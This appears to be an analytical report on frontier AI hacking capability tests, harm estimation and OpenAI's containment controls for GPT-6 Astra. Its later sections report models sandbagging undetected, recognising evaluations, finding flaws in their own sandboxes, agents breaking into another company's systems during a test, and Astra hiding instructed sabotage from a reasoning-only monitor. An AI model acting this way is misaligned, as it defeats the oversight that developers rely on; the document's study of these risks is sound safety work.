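When a model fails in a range, the result does not show whether it lacked a technical skill or lost track of its plan during a long attack, as The Decoder points out. A success is clearer, but these networks were easy targets. They had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and a model was not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, and planned harder ranges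 to find out.

| Range | What it simulates | Did the designers plant a route? | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview: 6 of 10. GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A 7-step attack on an industrial control system | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | An attack on a company network that follows many good security practices | No | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12. GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

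### Zero Energy

AISI tested OpenAI's two Astra models on Zero Energy, the well-defended network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on its machines that automatically looks for malicious activity. The models had to gain administrative control of the research section. According to Help Net Security, AISI gave them this objective and nothing else.

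AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short its twelfth. A model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is probably higher than that. Headlines mostly cited its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Even $429 is far less than a company would pay a team of specialists for a week.

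How the models worked may matter more than how fast they were. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Two did so the first time the range was used. If the people who design the tests can misjudge the pace of progress this badly, developers should be slow to assume that their next model will stay below a threshold.

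With the safeguards off and no security team on watch, the result does not prove that these models can break into any well-run company. The test had other limits too:

- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials.
- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they did not work well in the simulation.
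- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines.

Because of the setup error, the result is weak evidence about getting into a hardened network, though it is still good evidence about moving through one. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI described the starting position as "assumed compromise". AISI plans to strengthen the range's isolation and to test starting positions both outside and inside the network.

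The biggest gap in the testing is probably the lack of a security team. Without one, a model can experiment undisturbed for 15 hours, an advantage that real intruders often lack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results do not "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team".

Other limits could make the result understate what the model can do. AISI thinks that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human directing the model might each improve the result, and calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*. Many real networks are also less secure than Zero Energy. Haigh considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. That seems fair.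 The trial is stronger evidence of a risk to ordinary organisations than to the best-defended ones.

### Tests on real software

A simulated network contains only what its designers put there, including their mistakes, so real software is a better test of whether a model can find flaws that the software's makers and thousands of researchers have missed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a large test of this kind, which the security company Irregular ran in cooperation with OpenAI. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite gives a model current, off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted vulnerabilities, and an objective that the testers can verify. Some challenges require a zero-day, and others can be solved with a known flaw in a realistic configuration.

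GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular sorts the challenges by how difficult it expects them to be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. The zero in the last row is more informative. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

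Astra's individual finds illustrate the difference. It discovered a zero-day in a widely used database system that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. It found another in the engine that a common browser uses to run web pages' code, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox for that challenge. The sandbox keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer, and a real attacker would have needed another vulnerability to get through it. On an up-to-date mobile device, Astra found a flaw that let an app with permission to read text messages change or delete them. This gives an attacker far less than control of the phone.

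Irregular also ran shorter exercises to test individual skills. Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and vulnerability research, but scored only 52% at evading detection, compared with Sol's 51%. Evasion is the skill a security team would test most, so this small improvement is some reason to think that the absence of such a team in Zero Energy made a real difference.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

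On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said its tests could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical capability. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described Astra as having already reached critical hacking abilities, but OpenAI did not claim that until 1 September, after more tests.

OpenAI based part of its case on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks models to build exploits for known vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, according to noze. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a replacement from 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, all disclosed between June and August 2026. On this set, Astra's exploits ran code of its choosing in 39.0% of attempts and Sol's did so in 11.5%, according to noze.

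The fall from 100% to 39.0% is not a reliable measure of how much Astra had memorised, because the newer flaws may be harder and Sol's score fell by an even larger proportion. The comparison between the models is more reliable, since Astra succeeded more than three times as often as Sol on problems that neither is likely to have seen, though 20 flaws in one program is a narrow sample.

While working on the test's known flaws, Astra discovered two unknown ones (zero-days) in V8 and used them as part of an exploit. This was more relevant to the threshold than the score, because developing exploits for zero-days is one of the two ways to qualify as Critical, and a benchmark of known vulnerabilities can't show that a model finds new ones.

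OpenAI then turned to expert-led assessments of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer, the step missing from Irregular's browser challenge. In the operating system, it combined several vulnerabilities to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine. OpenAI concluded from all of this that Astra met the Critical threshold, and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

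### Is that "many hardened real-world critical systems"?

A model can qualify as Critical in two ways, and most of the September evidence concerns one of them, developing zero-day exploits. To meet OpenAI's requirements, the model must develop exploits of every severity that work in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and it must do so "without human intervention".

That evidence addresses "real-world" well and "hardened" fairly well. Browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily attacked programs, and their makers spend a lot on defending them. These programs also run in hospitals, banks and power companies, which is presumably why OpenAI counts them as critical systems. However, OpenAI reported no test on industrial control equipment.

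"Many" is harder to justify, because OpenAI described successes against one browser, one operating system and V8, which is part of a browser. Irregular's results add a database and some partial successes, but also a set of hardened targets that Astra could not break. The results may differ because the two companies define "hardened" differently, or because OpenAI's specialists gave the model more time or better tools. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI did not name its targets. It had a good reason not to while the vulnerabilities might still be unpatched.

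It is also unclear how strictly OpenAI interprets "without human intervention". Its announcement explained Critical as the ability to find and exploit flaws "without a person guiding each step", a phrase repeated in its *Safety overview* (2026). This condition is weaker, because a specialist who picks a promising part of the browser and steps in when the model gets stuck has intervened without guiding each step. OpenAI did not say how much its experts helped the model.

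The published evidence shows only that Astra could do this to a few very well-defended systems. OpenAI inferred that Astra could do it to many, which is plausible because a model that breaks a modern browser probably has skills that work elsewhere.

Zero Energy later strengthened the case under the other part of the definition, which covers new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The models had one broad goal and no planted attack path, and they developed new techniques to get through a hardened network. This part of the definition does not require many targets and, as worded, does not require real ones. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. A network with some protections turned off and nobody watching it is arguably not fully hardened.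 On balance, this is still the better argument for the rating, and it came three months after OpenAI had released the model.

### GPT-6.2 and the models of other companies

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical. According to the news site Infobae, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts on recent vulnerabilities in V8 and Chrome, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The older model's figure is lower than the 39.0% that noze gives for September. OpenAI may have changed the set of flaws or the test conditions, and with so few flaws, chance could also explain part of the difference between the older model's two figures. The newer model seems to have improved, but the exact amount is uncertain.

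GPT-6.2 Sol scored 50.5%, almost as high as GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI charges a quarter as much per token for Sol. A developer that reserved its strictest controls for its largest model would not have applied them to Sol.

Irregular tested the new generation too. GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. The 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved, and no model successfully attacked a fully protected target. The outside evidence on how models perform against the best defences therefore changed little between September and November, despite the higher benchmark score.

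Comparisons with other companies' models are patchier. On ExploitGym, noze gives 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5. These scores would put Claude Fable 5.1 level with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High. But they come from OpenAI's own table, and OpenAI can switch off its own safeguards but not Anthropic's, so the Claude scores may be too low if OpenAI tested the public versions. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both came close to completing The Last Ones, which suggests that this cyber range will soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart.

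None of these scores capture some abilities. CNA reported that in the week of AISI's December report, Anthropic announced that Claude models had found a new way to attack mathematical problems that secure encryption relies on, though Anthropic saw no immediate threat. Testing the models on a cyber range or a list of software flaws would not have revealed this.

Zero Energy would allow a fairer comparison, but by 1 December AISI had reported results only for OpenAI's models. It expects to test other companies' models later. Until it does, nobody outside Anthropic and Google can say with much confidence whether those two companies' best models would match Astra in the same network. Google's models are also missing from noze's table.

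### Precaution and self-assessment

OpenAI often bases its ratings on caution as much as on proof. It wrote in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it was "treating" the models as High, which leaves open whether they were. Its August statement about Astra was also precautionary, introducing stricter controls on development more than three weeks before OpenAI settled the rating.

The best reason for this approach is that a success in these tests is more informative than a failure. A model that breaks into a hardened browser has shown that it can, but one that fails may have had too small a budget or poor tools, or might even have held back. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without alerting its monitors, at least when testers pushed it to evade them. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more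 signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. These findings don't show that either model hid its cyber skills, but they make a low score less reassuring than it used to be.

The harm from delaying stricter controls is also hard to reverse. If OpenAI had waited for an outside result as strong as Zero Energy, it would have released GPT-6 Astra in September under the controls for a High model and discovered the mistake in December. Unnecessary caution mostly denies honest users some of the help they wanted, and a developer can loosen its controls once better evidence comes in.

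Developers can be too cautious, however. Once models score 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer show that any of them is below the threshold, so developers cannot rule out that each new release has crossed it. If they then rate every model Critical, the label no longer identifies the models that need the most care. Unsolved tests, such as Irregular's hardest challenges, are valuable because a model can still fail them.

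The other complaint is that developers evaluate their own models. OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the benchmarks, picked the software for its experts to attack and decided what to publish. Under its framework, OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would indicate a model has reached a threshold, but its September announcement gave no such score for Critical, so readers could not check Astra's results against one. The outside testers were only partly independent. Irregular worked with OpenAI and thanked it for its commitment to testing, and AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation to test a pre-release model without safeguards.

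The complaint has limited force in Astra's case, because OpenAI gave its own model the worse rating, delayed parts of its release and accepted restrictions that would annoy paying customers. A reputation for dangerous capability may attract some buyers, but delaying and restricting a product seems a poor way to advertise it. AISI's tests later supported the rating. They also gave some support to OpenAI's earlier, less visible decision to rate GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical, since Sol failed Zero Energy every time.

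Self-assessment is more worrying when a developer decides that a model falls just short of a threshold. That decision saves the company money and lets it release the model sooner. It also tends to attract less attention, because the company makes no dramatic announcement for outsiders to question. Outside testing would be most useful in these cases, provided the testers could publish their results, including failed attacks, before the release.

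## How is a test result turned into an estimate of harm?

A high score on a benchmark or a cyber range shows what a model can do when someone directs it at a target. Risk is the expected harm from the model's use, which also depends on who has access to it, how often they attack and what their victims lose. A mediocre model that ten thousand people use to guess passwords may add more harm than a highly capable one that no criminal can access. OpenAI's thresholds mostly concern capability, but Google's definition requires an estimate of added harm. Any developer that weighs the benefits of a release against its dangers needs at least a rough estimate.

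### Four factors

One way to estimate harm is to multiply four numbers: how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses these factors to model nine kinds of attack. It expresses all damage in dollars, which makes different attacks comparable but is a poor measure of injuries or stolen state secrets.

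Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 40 criminal groups extort companies. Each group makes five serious attempts a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a success costs the victim $5 million. That gives 20 successful attacks and $100 million of harm a year. A developer then releases a model that lets 20 more groups start extorting companies. Every group now makes ten attempts a year, and 15% of them succeed. That gives 90 successful attacks and $450 million of harm a year, so the model has added $350 million a year.

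The number of groups rises by half, each group makes twice as many attempts, and the chance of success rises by half. Each change is modest, but together they multiply the harm by 4.5. Capability tests bear most directly on the chance of success, and the increase in that chance alone would have raised the harm only to $150 million.

### The choice of baseline

The example compares the new model with a world in which criminals have no AI. Suppose instead that they can already download free tools, and that the original 40 groups would use them to make eight attempts each and succeed 12% of the time.

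| What attackers have (all figures invented) | Groups | Attempts per group | Chance of success | Damage per success | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 5 | 10% | $5m | $100m |
| Free tools only | 40 | 8 | 12% | $5m | $192m |
| The new model | 60 | 10 | 15% | $5m | $450m |

Against this baseline the new model adds $258 million, although neither the model nor its test scores have changed. If the developer believes that a general release would help defenders prevent $300 million of damage a year, the first baseline makes the release a net loss of $50 million and the second makes it a net gain of $42 million. (A careful developer would adjust the defenders' figure too, since they can also use the free tools.)

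Google's framework allows both baselines. Its cyber threshold compares a model with a world without generative AI, so the $350 million would count. But when Google decides whether to release the model, it may consider that equally capable models are already public, which supports using the $258 million. The older baseline is probably better for deciding whether a danger deserves attention, because it doesn't rise whenever another company carelessly releases a model, while the current one is better for estimating what a particular restriction would achieve.

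That second decision needs another factor, the chance that an attacker can use the model's full abilities. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker can, because determined people could still get past the safeguards on the best models at the time, but they suggest adding the factor as safeguards improve. If safeguards in the example kept the model from two thirds of the groups that wanted it, and those groups used the free tools instead, the added harm would fall from $258 million to $86 million a year. That $172 million reduction is the figure to weigh against the legitimate work the safeguards obstruct.

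### What changes for different attackers

The factor that a model changes depends on the attacker. Murray and colleagues sort attackers into five levels. The lowest level is amateurs with a few days to spare and up to $1,000, and the highest is the most capable states carrying out their highest-priority operations. A typical ransomware gang, which encrypts or steals a victim's data and demands payment, is in the middle, with about ten experienced people and perhaps $1 million.

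A model supplies knowledge that people with little skill lack, so it mainly increases how many of them attack and how likely they are to succeed. Among the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased harm by the largest proportion in invoice fraud by amateurs. AI could already write convincing personal emails and gather information about their recipients.

Ransomware groups are already skilled, so a model would probably mainly change how many attacks they attempt. The damage from each successful attack could also rise if a model helped them move from small firms to large ones. Murray and colleagues examined this possibility by modelling the same kind of gang attacking both. In their model, better AI sharply increased the number of successful attacks on small firms but only modestly increased the number on large firms, so they found no clear sign that gangs would move to larger targets.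 Their results for attacks on infrastructure were mixed.

The number of hostile states hardly changes, but a shortage of skilled staff limits what they can do, and a model could let the same staff run more operations at once. Murray and colleagues nevertheless estimated that the AI of late 2025 would reduce the harm from top-level espionage, reasoning that unreliable tools would slow or mislead expert attackers. Each factor in the estimate fell only a little, but multiplying them together lowered the total by a large amount. This result deserves little weight because the researchers attribute part of the fall to their method, which gave narrower ranges with AI than without it and so excluded the very harmful outcomes that raise an average.

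### Finding the expensive stages

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind start with the effort and resources an attacker needs. They argue that frontier AI is dangerous mainly because it could let attackers quickly and easily complete the stages of an attack that used to take rare skill or months of work.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a gang spends $50,000 on labour for an attack, including $40,000 to develop an exploit. A model that cuts the cost of developing the exploit by 90% reduces the total to $14,000, so the gang can afford more than three attacks for the original price of one. The same 90% saving on a stage that costs $2,000 would only reduce the total to $48,200. A test of the expensive stage is therefore far more informative about harm than a test of the cheap one.

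To find these stages, Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, along with Google's records of other incidents. They chose seven typical attacks, including phishing (deceptive messages), malware and the use of zero-days. They then looked for bottlenecks in each, using timelines of past breaches and experts' estimates of what each stage had cost. The final steps are to test models on the bottlenecks and estimate how much the models would save attackers. Rodriguez and colleagues compare the method to measuring inflation, because researchers can track the cost of a "basket" of attacks as models improve.

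In their first trial, Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. The model solved 11: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and related skills, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that AI at the time could make attackers faster and let them work at greater scale, but would not give them breakthrough abilities. They also thought that testers were paying too much attention to exploits and too little to reconnaissance and evasion.

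Those scores are now obsolete, and the pattern has changed too. In Irregular's later tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at the vulnerability research exercises but only about half the time at evading detection. The two sets of tests are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the stage where AI helps an attacker most can change within two years. The bottleneck analysis therefore needs regular updates.

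The framework calls for measurements of time saved, skill required and how easily a model can repeat a task against many targets, but the trial's published results are mostly success rates. A lower cost also doesn't translate directly into more attacks, because a gang that can break into three times as many companies still has to negotiate with them all and launder the money.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

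SaferAI's researchers fill this gap with expert judgement. Their pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), considers a gang that sends deceptive emails to a very large company, installs malware and then steals data or money. It estimates only one step, the gang's chance of developing and deploying the malware once the emails have worked. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% without AI.

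The researchers showed cybersecurity specialists five tasks from Cybench, a public benchmark. The fastest human team had needed seven minutes for the easiest task and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, the specialists estimated the gang's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI could solve. They then discussed their answers and revised them, but did not have to agree.

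The estimated chance rose from 25% to between 30% and 35% with the models of early 2025, and to between 40% and 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The specialists had 15 minutes per task and disagreed widely. Only seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded the responses of two people who had misunderstood what to estimate. The exercise shows that the method can be carried out, but the percentages are not robust.

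The later study of nine scenarios covers the whole chain. Its most detailed example is ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. Murray and colleagues estimate that, without AI, 10 gangs would make 200 attempts each, with a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million of damage per success, or about $102 million a year. Most of the $0.8 million is the victim's recovery cost of about $650,000. The rest is an average ransom of $550,000 multiplied by the 30% chance that the victim pays, so a gang's income is much smaller than the harm it does.

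Even this baseline depends on poor data. One security company put the average ransom payment in 2024 at $2.73 million, while another put it at about $550,000 in early 2025. Attackers do not publish their failures, and victims often do not disclose their losses, so the chance that an attack succeeds is even harder to estimate than the damage it causes.

For the estimates with AI, nine specialists went through the ransomware scenario in two rounds. Asking them about all nine scenarios would have taken far too long, so the researchers also had a language model play five imaginary experts. For the ransomware scenario, the imaginary experts' answers produced these totals:

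| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best models of late 2025 | $8.8m | $103m | $1.7bn |
| Models that can solve every task in the two benchmarks used | $30m | $196m | $2.9bn |

The high estimate in the first row is about 200 times the low one. If a developer had decided to treat $500 million a year as severe, it could not tell from this estimate whether the model would exceed that threshold. Expected harm is well above the most likely value because it is an average over all the possibilities, including a long tail of costly ones. The most likely value is almost the same as the figure without AI, so comparing only those two figures could understate the harm the model adds.

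The human specialists expected more harm than the imaginary experts did. The two groups gave similar answers for the chances of success, within 6% on average, but the imaginary experts' answers for quantities such as the number of attackers were sometimes as much as 70% lower. Because these differences multiply along the chain, the human estimates of the increase in harm could be more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The figures are more useful for finding where people disagree. For example, two people who argue about whether a model is "dangerous" may find that they agree about its skills and differ only on how many new criminals it would attract.

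The study has two limitations that matter especially for the strictest controls. It leaves out how defenders would respond, on the assumption that attackers adopt AI faster. It also can't estimate the harm from a kind of attack that nobody yet attempts, because the baseline then contains a zero, and any percentage increase in zero is still zero. OpenAI fears something close to this from a Critical model, which could let one person break into industrial systems that only states could attack before.

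An estimate of average harm can also miss rare disasters. If one success in a hundred in the invented example cost $1 billion instead of $5 million, the average damage would rise from $5 million to about $15 million, and the harm added by the model would also triple. Real attacks vary in this way. For example, techUK cites the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which caused severe and prolonged disruption. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers might prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount, which seems a better basis for a threshold about catastrophes.

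### What attackers have done with AI

Recorded misuse provides a partial check on these estimates. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its work. Anthropic was well placed to report the misuse because it could see how the group used Claude, but it did not name the victims or publish enough technical detail for outsiders to confirm its account.

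This case is some evidence against the idea that AI only hinders skilled state attackers. It doesn't show how much Claude helped, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the attackers would have broken into without it.

A more recent case appears to be larger. According to the security company CrowdStrike, a China-linked group called Vapor Panda used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, ITPro reports. ITPro does not give the number of successful break-ins or the group's earlier pace, so the case is evidence of the scale of attempted attacks but provides little evidence of uplift. ITPro also mentions LameHug, malware that Ukrainian authorities linked to the Russian group APT28, which used a language model to generate commands during an attack.

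By autumn 2026, the tools had spread well beyond states. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes programs that direct a team of AI agents to probe a system for weaknesses. Developers built them for legitimate penetration tests, but criminals quickly adopted them, often running them with open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The intelligence firm Infrawatch counted 10,848 services running such programs on 8,105 machines. These figures don't measure the number of attackers, because hired testers use the same software and one criminal can run many copies.

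Britain's NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, including some that shut down services or gave intruders a foothold, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). This is stronger evidence than a single company's account of its own product, but the NCSC has not said how much damage the attacks did.

Much less is certain about the attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. The department said on 27 November 2026 that some of its online services were disrupted, and later confirmed that a cyber attack was the cause. Payments continued as normal, and the department had found no evidence of lost customer data, although investigators were still checking. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled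 the attack. The government has not said which tools, how the attackers used them or who the attackers were. IBTimes UK cautions that its assessment is not a completed forensic finding.

The attack and the disruption are established, but the official judgement about AI's role is preliminary. Even if investigators confirm it, "enabled" could mean that AI found a way in that people would have missed, which would be evidence of considerable uplift, or that it wrote a script any competent intruder could have written, which would be evidence of hardly any. Until more details come out, the case shouldn't change anyone's estimate much.

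These cases involve misuse by outsiders, unlike the 2026 incidents in which developers' own agents attacked real systems during tests. None of the misuse cases supplies all four factors. The count of cases is also biased in both directions, because victims may never learn that an intruder used AI, while companies and ministers may be quick to blame AI.

### Old weaknesses and faster attacks

Sceptics can point to the NCSC's finding that most intrusions still succeed through familiar weaknesses. The autumn's automated attacks mostly relied on default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and weak points in the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. According to the NCSC, the tools gave attackers no ability that ordinary criminals lacked. If so, a model's ability to find zero-days may matter less to most victims than basic precautions such as changing passwords.

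Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, argued however that speed and scale have changed when he launched the agency's review, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* (2026). The NCSC similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals, according to its *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). The agency also warned that weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

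The sceptics' point is mostly about the kind of attack and the skill it takes, while the reply is mostly about the number of attempts. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals used to make 1,000 attempts a year and succeeded in 2% of them. If automation lets them make 20,000 cruder attempts and 1% succeed, the number of victims rises from 20 to 200, even with no new techniques. Harm would rise less than tenfold if the extra victims were small firms with little to steal, but it would still rise.

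In the nine-scenario study, the imaginary experts never rated attempts per attacker as the largest cause of a change in harm, because more attempts attract the police and require more computers and staff. Murray and colleagues finished their simulations in October 2025, before the free tools had spread. The events of autumn 2026 suggest that these limits were weaker than the experts assumed, at least for simple attacks.

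The reply is convincing about the threat as a whole, but it doesn't by itself justify strict controls on the most capable models. Criminals are carrying out many of the cheap, simple attacks with tools that the developer of a closed model cannot withdraw. The case for restricting a model like Astra depends more on rarer attacks that use zero-days against well-defended targets, and researchers have the least data on those attacks for the calculation.

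## What do the strictest controls require?

The strictest controls are meant to prevent these rarer attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three disasters the company planned for: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack that disrupts industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. OpenAI thinks such disasters could happen either because a malicious user directs the model or because the model takes a harmful action nobody asked for. The second possibility became a more serious concern in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

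### Why the controls start before release

A Critical model may already be able to attack well-defended systems late in training, while it is running code and using tools on the company's computers. A thief who copied the weights at that stage would have much the same model that customers get later, but without the classifiers and monitoring.

Some of the safeguards that protect the public are also missing during development. OpenAI had switched them off for the July test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes its public safeguards would have prevented the break-in. Even so, some capability tests have to run without those safeguards, so developers need another way to contain the model during them.

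OpenAI stopped some of its work while it strengthened that containment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the company's announcement of 1 September give the scope of the pauses:

- Immediately after the July break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume.
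- For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work, on its latest models intended for release. This included some of Astra's training.
- On 7 August, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Much of that work was still paused on 18 August.
- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, and restarted it on 28 August.
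- On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI did not publish the exact dates of the two-week pause. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. The slowdown was partial, since smaller-scale training continued under stricter rules. A pause gives a company time to fix its defences, but OpenAI itself decided when they were good enough for it to resume.

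### Isolation and monitoring during training

Isolation limits what a model can reach if it does something it shouldn't. OpenAI now runs code written by its models in stronger sandboxes and separates risky work from the internet and from its other networks. It designed the network controls so that a model could not get out by breaking into only one machine or supporting service.

A model that is good at finding flaws can look for them in its own sandbox. OpenAI tested this with 22 challenges, all but one involving a zero-day, based on the kinds of software it uses internally. Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these programs, because further barriers surround them. The result is still a good reason to have several barriers and to avoid building them all from software with similar weaknesses.

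Monitoring is meant to catch a model that gets past a barrier or misuses access it already has. In the system OpenAI described in August, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If the alert suggests a serious breach, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

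At those limits, a model could continue for about an hour after the system first detected a problem. That is soon enough to interrupt a long attack. In OpenAI's expert-led test, Astra took up to 12 hours to break the hardened operating system, and OpenAI barred the supervising experts from suggesting ideas or directions. But an hour is a long time if the model has found a password and is already copying files.

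Before the July incident, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and test in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such runs with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which might help explain why a company would monitor only the runs it considered riskiest.

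Monitoring works less well if the model can control what its reasoning reveals. OpenAI told models to follow rules in their chains of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a simulated company system and hide it, Astra was also much better than Sol at evading a monitor that could read only its reasoning. A monitor built for the test, which could also see the model's actions, missed almost nothing. But OpenAI's regular monitoring system sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to page the security team.

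In these tests, OpenAI told the model to hide, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text. The tests show that the monitors can fail, but provide little evidence of how often they would fail in ordinary use. OpenAI also requires each Astra model to pass behavioural tests before staff can use it, and then restricts its use for an initial period.

### Protecting the weights

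OpenAI protects Astra's weights from theft by encrypting saved copies, limiting who can access them, restricting outgoing network traffic and watching for attempts to remove the files. It also has a programme to detect insiders who might steal the weights.

These protections could fail if an employee with legitimate access stole the weights, if a capable state broke in, or if the model itself helped to extract the weights. Encryption helps less while the model is running, because the computers need the weights in usable form. OpenAI publishes test scores for refusals but none for weight security. Publishing security details could help attackers, but OpenAI could let independent testers report only an overall result. A theft would be especially serious because the developer could not withdraw the stolen copy, whereas it can correct a faulty classifier within days or weeks.

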